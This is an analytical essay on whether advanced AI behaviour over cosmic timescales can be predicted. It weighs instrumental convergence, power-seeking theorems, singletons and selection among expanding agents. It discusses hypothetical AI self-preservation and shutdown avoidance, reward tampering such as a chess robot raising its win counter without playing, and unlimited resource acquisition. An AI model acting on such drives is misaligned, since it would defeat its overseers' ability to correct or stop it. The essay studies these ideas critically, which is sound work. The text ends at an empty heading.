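# Can Anyone Know What an AI Would Do Over Billions of Years?

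## What is being predicted, and over what span of time

Several philosophers and AI researchers have tried to predict what advanced artificial intelligence would do over cosmic timescales, the millions to trillions of years in which stars and galaxies change. They commonly suggest that such an AI would keep its goals, gather resources and spread through space. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described how a civilisation with machine intelligence and very advanced manufacturing could build von Neumann probes, machines that travel to a planet, set up a factory there and launch more probes towards other stars. In time, the resources of the whole accessible universe might become some kind of infrastructure, perhaps computing hardware. Bostrom wrote that, from outside, the process might take "a very simple and predictable form", a sphere of technology centred on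 Earth and growing at a significant fraction of the speed of light. He predicted much less about the inside. Whether the sphere would contain lives and experiences, and of what kind, would depend on how the process began and on the dynamics that shaped it afterwards.

The outward expansion is simple to calculate. If the frontier moves at speed v, then after time t the sphere has radius vt and volume (4/3)πv³t³, and it takes in new space at the rate 4πv³t². At half the speed of light, the radius after a million years would be 500,000 light years, far more than the width of the Milky Way. The amount of matter inside would grow less smoothly, because matter is clumped. Bostrom (2012) described the stages of this growth in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*. The growth rate would be spiky while the probes took nearby planets and star systems, roughly proportional to t while they spread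 through the flat disc of the Milky Way, spiky again among the nearest galaxies, and roughly proportional to t² on scales where galaxies are more or less evenly distributed. It would eventually fall to zero, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries remote regions out of reach. The calculation requires a speed, a starting point and somebody who keeps launching probes, but it doesn't depend on what the probes are for.

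### Physics, outward behaviour and inner content

The picture of the sphere depends on three kinds of claims. Claims about physics cover how much matter and energy are within reach and how long they will last. Claims about outward behaviour cover whether an agent survives, gathers resources and expands. Claims about inner content cover what the agent uses its resources for. Evidence for one kind of claim may not support another.

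The physical claims have the best support and set the time scale. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, give or take 0.1%, according to Columbia University's *New High-Definition Pictures of the Baby Universe* (2025). The Sun will leave its present, stable phase in about 6.5 billion years, according to *The fates of Solar system analogues with one additional distant planet* (2016), and then swell into a red giant. Schröder and Smith's *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited* (2008) puts the Sun's great loss of mass as a red giant at 7.59 billion years from now. Recorded history covers about 5,000 years, a figure Bostrom takes from the historian Vaclav Smil in a longer 2009 paper, also called *The Future of Humanity*.

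The longest relevant span is the period in which galaxies keep forming stars. Adams and Laughlin (1996) estimated it in *A Dying Universe* from the supply of gas. A typical disc galaxy has enough gas to keep up its present rate of star formation for 5 to 15 billion years, but the rate will drop as the gas runs down. If it drops in proportion to the remaining gas, the supply lasts for the original time multiplied by ln(M₀/M₁), where M₀ is the mass of gas at the start and M₁ the mass at the end. Adams and Laughlin took the extreme case, from ten billion solar masses of gas down to one, where the logarithm is about 23 and the supply lasts 120 to 350 billion years. Gas returned to space by dying stars lengthens this time three- or fourfold, fresh gas falling into the galaxy may add a factor of up to two, and star formation may slow more sharply than the simple rule assumes. After these corrections,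 they expected normal star formation to end between one trillion and 100 trillion years from now. The smallest stars, with about a tenth of the Sun's mass, burn for a comparable time of about ten trillion years.

| Span | Length | As a multiple of recorded history |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded history | about 5,000 years | 1 |
| Lower end of the cosmic timescale | 1 million years | 200 |
| Time until the Sun leaves its stable phase | about 6.5 billion years | 1.3 million |
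| Age of the universe | 13.8 billion years | 2.8 million |
| Time until normal star formation ends | 1 to 100 trillion years | 200 million to 20 billion |

If a trillion years shrank to one year, recorded history would take up about a sixth of a second. Any prediction about an AI's conduct over such a span therefore extends far beyond the record of how agents and institutions behave. Astronomers are better placed because they can observe stars and galaxies at many different ages now and fit the theory to them. They still have to assume that the laws of physics will stay the same, which nobody can check in advance. Adams and Laughlin call this assumption an "article of faith", though one that the history of the universe so far gives little reason to doubt.

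Even in physics, confidence drops as the question becomes more detailed. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the far future of the universe, treats the Sun's later evolution as a well-established part of stellar theory, but the fate of the Earth is much less settled. As the Sun loses mass, the Earth's orbit widens in inverse proportion to the mass that remains. Schröder and Smith calculate a loss of about 33%, which on its own would widen the orbit to about 1.5 times its present size. A loss of a quarter, the figure in the 2016 paper on Solar system analogues, would widen it to only 1.33 times. At the same time, tidal forces and drag in the Sun's outer gas pull the planet inwards. Whether the Earth survives is a close question, and the answer depends on quantities that hardly affect the prediction that the Sun will become a giant.

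How far ahead a prediction reaches is separate from how detailed it is, and a later outcome can be easier to predict than an earlier one. When Adams and Laughlin wrote, they could not tell whether the Milky Way would collide with the neighbouring Andromeda galaxy when the two draw close in about six billion years, because nobody had measured Andromeda's sideways motion well enough. They were much surer that the two galaxies and the rest of their local group would merge into one system within roughly 100 billion to a trillion years, because gravity binds them together. In the longer of the 2009 papers, Bostrom makes the same point with the example of a traveller. We may be unable to predict where she will be one hour into her journey but still be able to predict that she will have arrived after five.

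Knowing a traveller's destination helps us predict where they will end up, and knowing how gravity works helps us predict how galaxies will move. Predicting an AI's outward behaviour in the distant future needs a similar basis, and the usual candidate is a set of incentives rather than a physical law. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. An AI whose final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would want computer hardware as an instrumental goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, such as survival and resources. If this is true, an observer could predict part of what an AI does without knowing its final goal.

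We can't predict what an AI would do from what is physically possible alone. Bostrom proposes a "Technological Completion Conjecture", which says that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people or their successors will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if this is right and the capabilities include self-copying probes, it does not follow that anybody will launch one. Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability does not imply using it in a particular way, or at all.

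Another claim about outward behaviour is that a singleton will be in charge, meaning a single decision-maker at the top level of the world that no rival can overrule. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says it must be able to prevent threats to its own existence and supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or an extremely capable machine could qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. The concept matters for long-range prediction because a singleton has no competitors to force it to change course. But we could predict that a singleton will exist without knowing what it will contain, since it may include many kinds of people or machines with their own aims.

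Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the best-known claim about inner content, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. If so, knowing how intelligent an AI is would help an observer very little in predicting what it would do with a galaxy. The observer would need to know which goals the AI started with and whether it kept them.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is about the possibility of keeping goals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Lock-in is a state in which an agent or institution keeps its goals and its control for a very long time. Forethought defines the word more broadly, as any point after which some important feature of the long-run future is much less uncertain,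 so human extinction also counts.

The essay opens with five views of the distant future, which differ in the layers they try to predict. The first is that humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years, a claim about outward events alone. The second is that Darwinian pressure will drive life across the stars and towards maximal reproduction, which predicts both the expansion and its purpose. The third is that moral reflection will lead intelligent beings to one particular higher goal, which is a prediction about inner content. The fourth is the sceptical view that nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose to do in the following thousand years. Forethought defends the fifth, that civilisation could stabilise many of its features for millions or trillions of years, but in many different forms, so the result depends on what happens early on. This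 is close to what Bostrom wrote about the inside of the sphere. Nobody can predict the content now, though it might become predictable later.

### Feasible, likely, or true on a condition

Claims about the same layer can still differ in strength. Calling something feasible means that it could happen if someone with enough resources tried. Calling it likely means that someone probably will try and succeed. A conditional prediction has the form "if this kind of AI exists, it will do that", and leaves open whether such an AI will ever exist.

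Forethought says it is "mostly making claims about feasibility as opposed to likelihood". Its boldest claim is that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an AGI-based institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could keep pursuing its goals for at least millions of years, and possibly for trillions. The essay only briefly discusses whether anyone would want this.

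It also lists two claims that it does not argue for. The first is that the future, seen from today, is necessarily very contingent. Perhaps almost nobody would build an ultra-stable institution with a goal they could not later change, or perhaps most people would reach similar ideas about what is good after long enough reflection. The second is that extreme stability would necessarily take a lot of dedicated effort. It might come about without anyone setting out to create it, once people had stopped ageing, had no major technologies left to invent, and could easily give AI systems any goal they liked.

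The singleton hypothesis holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called this an open question but thought it "more likely true than not". He cited the long trend from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies, and technologies such as surveillance that might help a single authority form. He granted that other technologies, such as cryptography, might work against it.

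In 2009, Bostrom wrote that his sphere "might" come about. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he considered it likely if there were a superintelligent singleton, meaning an agent far more capable than any human and without serious rivals. He argued that an extremely wide range of final goals would give such an agent a reason to acquire resources without limit. He also listed cases in which this argument is weaker. An agent that needs a lot of resources for space travel may gain too little from expanding, a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything, and an agent unsure whether powerful rivals exist faces strategic problems that, he wrote, nobody yet fully understands. Even where the incentives hold, he expected them to make the general direction of the agent's behaviour predictable, but not its specific actions.

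Readers can easily mistake a conditional prediction for an unconditional forecast, and the two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a superintelligent singleton would expand through space, but gives only a 10% chance to such a singleton ever existing. The probability of expansion by this route is then 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Readers can make a similar mistake with claims about what is possible. Forethought considers it more likely than not that a trillion-year stable society is possible, leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, and suggests that its arguments fairly robustly support a subjective probability of at least 20%. Both judgements are about whether such a society could exist, so the probability that one will exist must be lower, unless everyone who could build one is certain to do so.

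### Belief without certainty

Numbers of this sort are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Bostrom uses them to argue that predictability is a matter of degree. If people can rule out even one scenario, or show that some ways of spreading probability over the scenarios are less reasonable than others, the future is to some degree predictable. He places human knowledge in the "vast gulf" between knowing exactly what will happen and having no clue. That seems right, but it is a modest conclusion, because a credence can be coherent and still rest on almost no evidence.

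One safeguard is to ask whether a claim is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. The estimate for the end of star formation is falsifiable even though nobody will be there to see the last star form, because a telescope could find that galaxies hold far less gas than the calculation assumes. The Technological Completion Conjecture is harder to falsify. Bostrom notes that it would be false if some possible technology stayed out of reach even after an indefinitely prolonged effort. The conjecture therefore has content, but no finite run of failures could show that this had happened.

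Predictions about AI over cosmic timescales need the same examination. Can current evidence support claims about outward behaviour and inner content, or only about the physics? Could anyone test those claims, at least in part, within a human lifetime? If the credences stay low or vague, should they still affect any decisions people have to make today?

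## Why shared incentives might make the distant future easier to predict

There are four arguments for thinking that an AI's outward behaviour is predictable over cosmic timescales. Agents with almost any final goal may have the same reasons to survive and gather resources. A very capable agent may find some way to reach its goal, so the outcome is easier to predict than the individual actions. Unstable conditions tend to give way eventually to permanent ones. Where many agents compete, the few that expand may end up with most of the resources. Any one of these arguments could succeed even if the others failed, but they don't all apply to the same kind of world.

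### Reasons that many goals share

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) thought it possible to predict the behaviour of an AI that had improved itself over many generations, because he expected self-improvement to make such systems more alike. He started with the utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. According to a theorem in economics, an agent must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person would drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever being better off by their own standards.

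Competitors and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting. A self-improving AI could search itself for every possible weakness, and Omohundro expected it to remove them all unless that took too many resources. Bostrom is more cautious. He points out that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever opponent loses little by being somewhat inconsistent, and saves some effort. A singleton, which has no rivals, might be such an agent.

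From this picture of a rational agent, Omohundro (2008) derived several "drives" in *The basic AI drives*, which he defined as tendencies that advanced AI systems of any design will have "unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to get more resources if they would improve its play. Neither reason depends on a fear of death or a love of wealth. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), published on his website, explains each drive starting from the goal of playing good chess. But a forecaster still has to know whether anyone has counteracted the drives. Omohundro doubted that simple barriers would stop a system from improving itself, because an intelligent system would treat them as problems to solve.

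Bostrom described this kind of reasoning alongside two other ways to predict a superintelligent agent. If its designers can give it a particular goal and make it keep that goal, an observer who knows their intentions can predict what it will pursue. If engineers create it by copying a human brain into software, it may inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. Both methods could reveal something about the agent's motives, but they require knowledge of particular people and projects that may not exist yet. Prediction from convergent reasons requires much less. Although a subject cleverer than the forecaster is usually harder to predict, Bostrom expected this method to work better the more intelligent the agent is, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it.

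Self-preservation is the simplest case. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own existence. Bostrom noted that a software agent that can copy itself doesn't need any particular machine or copy to keep running, as long as something with the same goal does. He therefore considered goal preservation more fundamental than survival. Omohundro gave the example of a book-loving agent that someone alters so that it burns books. The agent would survive but work against its original goal.

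This reasoning assumes that the agent judges the future by the goal it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalised the reasoning for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and looked for situations where it fails. The paper concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and evaluates them with its current utility function. An agent that judged each possible future by the goal it would have by then could give itself a goal that is easy to achieve. Omohundro described a related failure in a chess robot whose goal is to increase the number in an internal register that counts its wins. The robot could raise the number without playing. Whether an agent protects its goals therefore depends on its internal design as well as its intelligence.

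*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Southan, Ward and Semler, denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. An agent that has dropped a goal can't be failing to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. A forum comment defending the paper, *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, grants that keeping a goal normally makes success more likely and is usually rational. That concession preserves much of the case for predictability, because forecasting depends more on what agents tend to do than on what rationality forbids. But a tendency allows exceptions, some of which Bostrom lists himself, and billions of years would give them many chances to occur.

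Resource acquisition needs a further argument, because an agent might stop once it had enough. Bostrom replied that mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, and that self-copying probes would make both very easy to collect. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter for defences, or for computers that planned how to use the planet better. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep building equipment to check its count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would still continue if it had no better use for its resources.

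Bostrom also considered impatient agents. Suppose an agent discounts the future at a constant rate r per year. A probe launched in year t uses resources worth c and brings in resources worth g after d years. Its value to the agent today is e^(−rt) × (g·e^(−rd) − c). Whether this is positive doesn't depend on t. As Bostrom argued, an agent that finds expansion worthwhile will not lose interest just because the next gains lie further in the future.

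But the delay d makes a large difference. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a probe that yields resources after ten years must return about 1.1 times the resources used to send it. After a thousand years it must return about 22,000 times as much, and after a million years the required multiple has more than 4,000 digits. An agent with this discount rate might spread among neighbouring stars and never cross to another galaxy. The prediction that a sphere will keep growing from galaxy to galaxy therefore applies to extremely patient agents, and the argument from convergent reasons doesn't show that AI systems would be that patient.

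The same difficulty affects every convergent reason. Suppose survival raises the chance of reaching a goal from p₀ to p₁, reaching the goal is worth V to the agent, and what it must give up to secure survival is worth c. The agent will act if (p₁ − p₀)V is greater than c. Omohundro and Bostrom give good reasons to think that p₁ is greater than p₀ for a wide range of goals, but they don't establish how much greater, and c includes any damage to the other things the agent values. If V is 100 and survival raises the chance from 50% to 51%, survival is worth 1, and an agent that would have to give up 2 to secure it will let someone switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that knowing the direction of an effect without its size is enough to identify an incentive but not to predict behavior. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that an agent may have several goals, and that what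 helps with one may not help with the whole set.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that something is useful to many agents, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Predicting unlimited expansion requires a similarly strong claim about degree, because an agent that takes the resources of one star system and then stops has also sought resources. Several researchers have tried to prove theorems about how strong the tendency to seek resources is, but this work also has critics.

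Heylighen (2026) rejects the approach altogether in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Heylighen argues that instrumental convergence can't happen because so many variables interact in an open environment that no physical computer could evaluate a realistic utility function. This objection is strong for agents that calculate the best possible action, but weaker for agents that reason roughly. People can't calculate their utility functions either, but Bostrom gives the example that people with very different aims in life still find it useful to file their tax returns.

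### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a superintelligence with the chess program Stockfish 17. They point out that we could predict Stockfish's moves only if we played at least as well as it does, yet we can easily predict that it will beat us. They conclude that as an AI gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict exactly what it will do but easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

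Yudkowsky made the argument earlier in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. The player in that essay is Garry Kasparov. In a second example, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and Yudkowsky can't guess the turns but knows where the trip will end. The prediction that Kasparov will win has real content, because a draw or a loss would falsify it. Yudkowsky says he can make this prediction because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve.

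We don't know what goal a future AI will have. Imagine that a programmer may have reversed Stockfish's aim, so that it tries to lose. The program is as skilled as before, but an observer who doesn't know which version is playing can't predict who will win. More generally, let F be some feature of the distant future and g a goal the AI might have. Then P(F) = Σ P(g) × P(F | g), summing over all possible goals. Greater skill pushes P(F | g) towards 1 when the goal requires F and towards 0 when it rules F out, but it leaves P(g) as uncertain as before. If there are 100 equally likely goals and each requires a different use of the galaxy, each use has a probability of 1%, even if the agent is perfectly capable. But if 90 of the 100 goals require expansion, then expansion is 90% likely. The Stockfish argument therefore depends on the argument from convergent reasons to show that most of the goals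 have something in common.

A chess game also has a definite end, and the rules determine who has won. An AI's plans over a billion years might not have an end point, and what looks like the result might be only a stage. For example, an agent could store energy for most of that time before using any of it. A forecaster would therefore have to predict when things happen as well as what the agent finally achieves.

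Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, think that intelligence makes a system less predictable. They argue that intelligence is closely tied to the ability to predict, so a system that a less intelligent one could easily predict would not be very intelligent. They also reject the reply that knowing a system's goal is enough to predict it, as with the Go program AlphaGo. If a goal is just a summary of how a system behaves, we have to predict the behaviour before we can know the goal. If the system learned its goal in training, we can't be sure what it learned. A robot that seems to have learned to find the red square in a maze might start painting the floor red once it has some paint. Engineers would avoid this problem if they could write a goal directly into the system, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider that a fantasy for the kinds of AI now in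 prospect. These problems are serious for predicting an AI's inner content, but they matter less for predicting its outward behaviour, provided that most of the goals it might have favour the same behaviour.

Unpredictable steps can also produce predictable results without any intelligence. A commenter in *SEQ RERUN Belief in Intelligence*, a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, gave the example of 10,000 fair coin tosses, in which the number of heads will fall between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a similar example from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it lands in hot water, but we know the ice will melt. Coins and molecules are predictable because many separate events average out, whereas a goal-seeking agent would be predictable because it corrects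 its mistakes. This difference matters if a single AI is in charge, because there would then be only one final goal and no others to average it with.

Chaos is another objection. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even much better measurements extend a forecast only slightly. If the error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise add only ten days. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson point out that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical climate. No amount of intelligence removes this limit, because nobody can measure the starting conditions perfectly. The statistics of a chaotic system often stay predictable, but sometimes they also change unpredictably, and sometimes the system can settle into any of several patterns, depending on how it started.

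Readers of the post replied that an agent can steer events as well as forecast them. People deal with the weather by preparing for whatever happens, and an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. An agent that keeps correcting its course may reach its goal in a world it can't predict. Another reader noted that this works only while the agent stays in contact, because a chaotic system soon drifts from the agent's goal once the steering stops. Contact across a galaxy would be slow, since a probe 1,000 light years from home would wait at least 2,000 years for a reply.

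The reply is convincing about what an agent could achieve, but it helps much less with making predictions today. We would have to foresee which goal the agent will have, and we can't correct our forecast along the way. If small early events decide the goal, chaos could make inner content unpredictable even though the agent steers very well.

### Conditions that last once they begin

In *Resources for Part II*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an outcome can be more predictable than the path to it, because many paths lead to the same destination. This can be true even if nobody aims for the destination, as long as it is an absorbing state, which is one that is never left once entered. Bostrom's traveller, for example, stays at her destination once she gets there.

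Bostrom applied this to four kinds of future: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau not far above the present level of technology, and a "posthuman" condition radically different from human life so far. If humanity dies out, it stays extinct, so the cumulative probability of extinction can only rise with time. Repeated collapse becomes less likely over time, because every cycle brings another chance that civilisation will die out or break through to something new. A plateau could last longer, since a very stable political system might use surveillance to prevent change, but Bostrom expected it to become less likely too.

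To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that in each century an undecided world has a 1% chance of extinction, a 1% chance of beginning an irreversible expansion into space, and a 98% chance of staying undecided. After n centuries, the chance that the world is still undecided is 0.98ⁿ, and extinction and expansion each have half of the remaining probability.

| Time | Still undecided | Extinct | Expanding |
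|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centuries | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 100 centuries | 13% | 43% | 43% |
| 1,000 centuries | about 2 in a billion | 50% | 50% |

We can predict much more confidently that the world will have reached an end state, either extinction or expansion, after 1,000 centuries than after ten. But waiting longer doesn't help us predict which one. If the chance of extinction per century is a and the chance of expansion is b, the probability that expansion comes first is b/(a + b). This is 50% when the two chances are equal, and 91% when a is 0.1% and b is 1%. A forecaster who doesn't know the ratio of a to b will be as unsure which end state the world will be in after a trillion years as after 100,000.

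The argument also depends on the chance of reaching an end state staying high enough. Bostrom noted that an unsettled pattern is certain to end eventually unless the chance of its ending falls to zero quickly enough. If the total chance of 2% halves every century, about 96% of the worlds in this example never reach either end state. Suppose instead that the chance falls more slowly, from 2% in the first century to half of 2% in the second, a third of 2% in the third, and so on. Every world then eventually reaches an end state with probability one, but about 62% are still undecided after a trillion years. Knowing that every world eventually settles may therefore be of little help in predicting its state on a cosmic timescale.

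The argument also depends heavily on the word "irreversible". Bostrom accepted that a posthuman civilisation might return to a human condition, though he thought the yearly chance of this might fall over time. If every expanding civilisation in the original example had a 0.1% chance of extinction each century, about 19% of the worlds would be expanding after 100,000 years, rather than 50%, and only about 2 in 100,000 would be after a million years. Extinction is about as close to a true absorbing state as anything in this subject, but it is much less clear that expansion under an AI's control is one.

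### Selection among many agents

Selection could make expansion predictable even if most agents had no interest in it. Suppose there are 1,000 independent agents with equal resources. All but one keep what they have, and the other doubles its holdings at regular intervals by taking unclaimed resources. After ten doublings it owns about half of all claimed resources, and after twenty it owns 99.9%. The speed of light would eventually slow this growth, but an observer who knew nothing about the typical agent could still predict that most of the claimed resources would belong to one that expands.

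In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out how selection would shape a wave of colonisation, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. His model treats space as nearly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A craft, or "seed", lands at an oasis and grows a colony, which launches more seeds. Each generation takes a time T = s + δ + x/v to advance a distance x, where s is how long a colony grows before launching, δ is how long a seed needs to stop, and v is its speed. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, it founds G = N/A new colonies, as long as the oases ahead are empty.

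Whatever the first colonists wanted, colonists at the leading edge will be those who make the average speed x/T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or more. Suppose the colonies at the front each founded two new ones. Some could then launch earlier or send their seeds further, and although fewer seeds would survive, these colonies would not die out. They would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until no colony can gain speed this way. At that point, even if a colony launches a million seeds, only one on average founds a new colony.

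Hanson acknowledged that his model requires colonists' values to differ or be able to change, and colonies to be free to act on them. It also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever arrives first, and that the process goes on long enough for selection to dominate. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, raises a doubt about whether there would be enough generations for this. Hanson's colonists make fairly short hops. A frontier that crosses 100,000 light years in hops of 100 light years goes through 1,000 generations, but a civilisation that sends probes straight to distant targets goes through very few, so selection has far fewer chances to act.

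Selection may also make a civilisation's expansion easier to predict than what it does with the space it occupies. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) imagines two neighbouring civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who turn star systems into homes for large numbers of happy people, and the Locusts, who want only to spread as fast as possible, and asks how much of an advantage the Locusts would have. If the advantage is large, the Locusts take nearly everything, and we can predict both the expansion and its purpose from selection. If the Eudaimonians can spread almost as fast and build their happy worlds behind the frontier, we can predict the expansion from selection but not how the settled space will be used.

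All of this depends on competition. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants' behavior will depend on how strongly they coordinate. Biologists can use selection to predict what creatures do because creatures compete with little coordination on large scales. A singleton has no competitors, which should help it keep its goals but also means that nobody will take its place if it doesn't expand into space. It might even prefer not to expand. Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its own stability could have reason to avoid technologies that make rebellion easier, and independent colonies in space could end its supremacy.

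The argument from selection is therefore weakest for a singleton, where the argument from stability is strongest, so a forecaster can't count both in favour of the same world. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a singleton, with a 60% chance that it would expand, and a 50% chance of many competing agents, with a 90% chance that some of them would expand. The overall probability of expansion is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 75%. The probability that an AI will expand and keep its original goals is lower, because selection in the competitive world can replace those goals with ones that spread faster.

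A singleton could also give way to the competition that Hanson describes. If it filled a galaxy, it would have to keep its colonies loyal across tens of thousands of light years, and they could start to compete with each other if their goals began to differ.

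## What the mathematics of power-seeking does and does not predict

Survival and resources would help an agent reach many different goals, but a forecaster can't tell from this how many of those goals would lead the agent to seek survival and resources. Several researchers have tried to answer this with theorems. Nobody knows what goal a future AI will have, so the researchers consider a wide range of possible goals and work out how many favour a given choice. If nearly all of them did, we could predict the choice without knowing the goal.

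### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The best-known theorem comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the states those actions lead to. The agent's goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. At each step the agent collects the reward of its current state, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, and the closer it is to 1, the more patient the agent is.

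The main example has eight states. The agent starts at a fork, where it can enter the left room, enter the right room or shut down. Shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. Each room has an entrance and two further states, and the agent cannot return to the fork. In the right room, it can stay in either of the two further states for ever. In the left room, it can stay in only one of them and can visit the other at most every second step.

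The right room therefore offers everything the left room does and a little more. Suppose a reward function makes left better than right. If we swap the rewards of the left room's states with those of the matching states on the right, the agent can get the same rewards on the right that it previously got on the left, so right becomes better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many relabellings (ways of sharing out the same rewards among the states) favour right as favour left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour an option.

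A perfectly patient agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future. The fork and the two entrances don't affect this average, because the agent passes through them only once. There are 120 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the other five states. Going right is best in 56 of them, going left in 30 and shutting down in 28, and the remaining six are ties. With the rewards 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, however, going left and going right are each best in 48 cases and shutting down in 24. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only that going right is best in at least as many cases as going left, and doesn't specify how many more.

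The tendency to avoid shutdown can become much stronger in a larger world. If a patient agent can choose to stay forever in any of 1,000 states with different rewards, and one of them is shutdown, then shutdown is best in only one case in 1,000. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive lets the player settle into thousands of other patterns.

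They define power as the average value an agent could obtain across many reward functions, leaving out the reward of its present state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward of s, and E is the average over reward functions. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent is almost perfectly patient, its power is 0.5 after shutdown, about 0.58 in the left room and about 0.67 in the right room. The figure for the right room is the average of the higher of two random draws.

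An optimal agent doesn't always seek more power, even on this definition. Turner and colleagues describe another small world in which one path leads to a power of 0.75 and the other to 0.67. The path to less power is still optimal with a probability of two-thirds, because the other path is a detour for most reward functions.

The result for perfectly patient agents also predicts where they tend to end up, but not when they get there. An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future can spend its first billion years somewhere else without lowering that average. Turner and colleagues add that their theorems apply to optimal behaviour in worlds with finitely many states, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources.

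### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. Its model universe is divided into separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state. Some actions use up resources and others produce them, and the agent can spend resources gained in one region in any other. The model can include space travel by making distant regions unreachable until the agent has spent the resources needed to get there.

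Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region. If it can extract resources there without a lasting disadvantage, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan exploits that region. This also holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

Their example is a universe of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit is permanent and produces one unit of energy, while flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or back uses one unit. In one such universe, region A has ten 0s and ten 1s, and region B has ten unburnt bits. An agent that wants as many 1s as possible in A, and doesn't care about B, will burn all ten bits in B and use the energy to fill A with 1s. An agent that wants 0s in A will also burn everything in B, but will fill A with 0s. If we knew only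 that the agent wanted one or the other, we could predict that it would burn everything in B, but not whether it would fill A with 0s or 1s.

This is a clear case of instrumental convergence, and it shows that convergence applies to means and not to ends. But the prediction about B depends on the strong conditions that the agent always finds the best plan, that no rival stops it, and that it cares very little about B. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would trade with a region's inhabitants if it gained more by trading than by force, but they expect this only while the agent is not much more powerful than the inhabitants. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a real AI would care so little about B.

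### Does counting goals tell us about a real agent?

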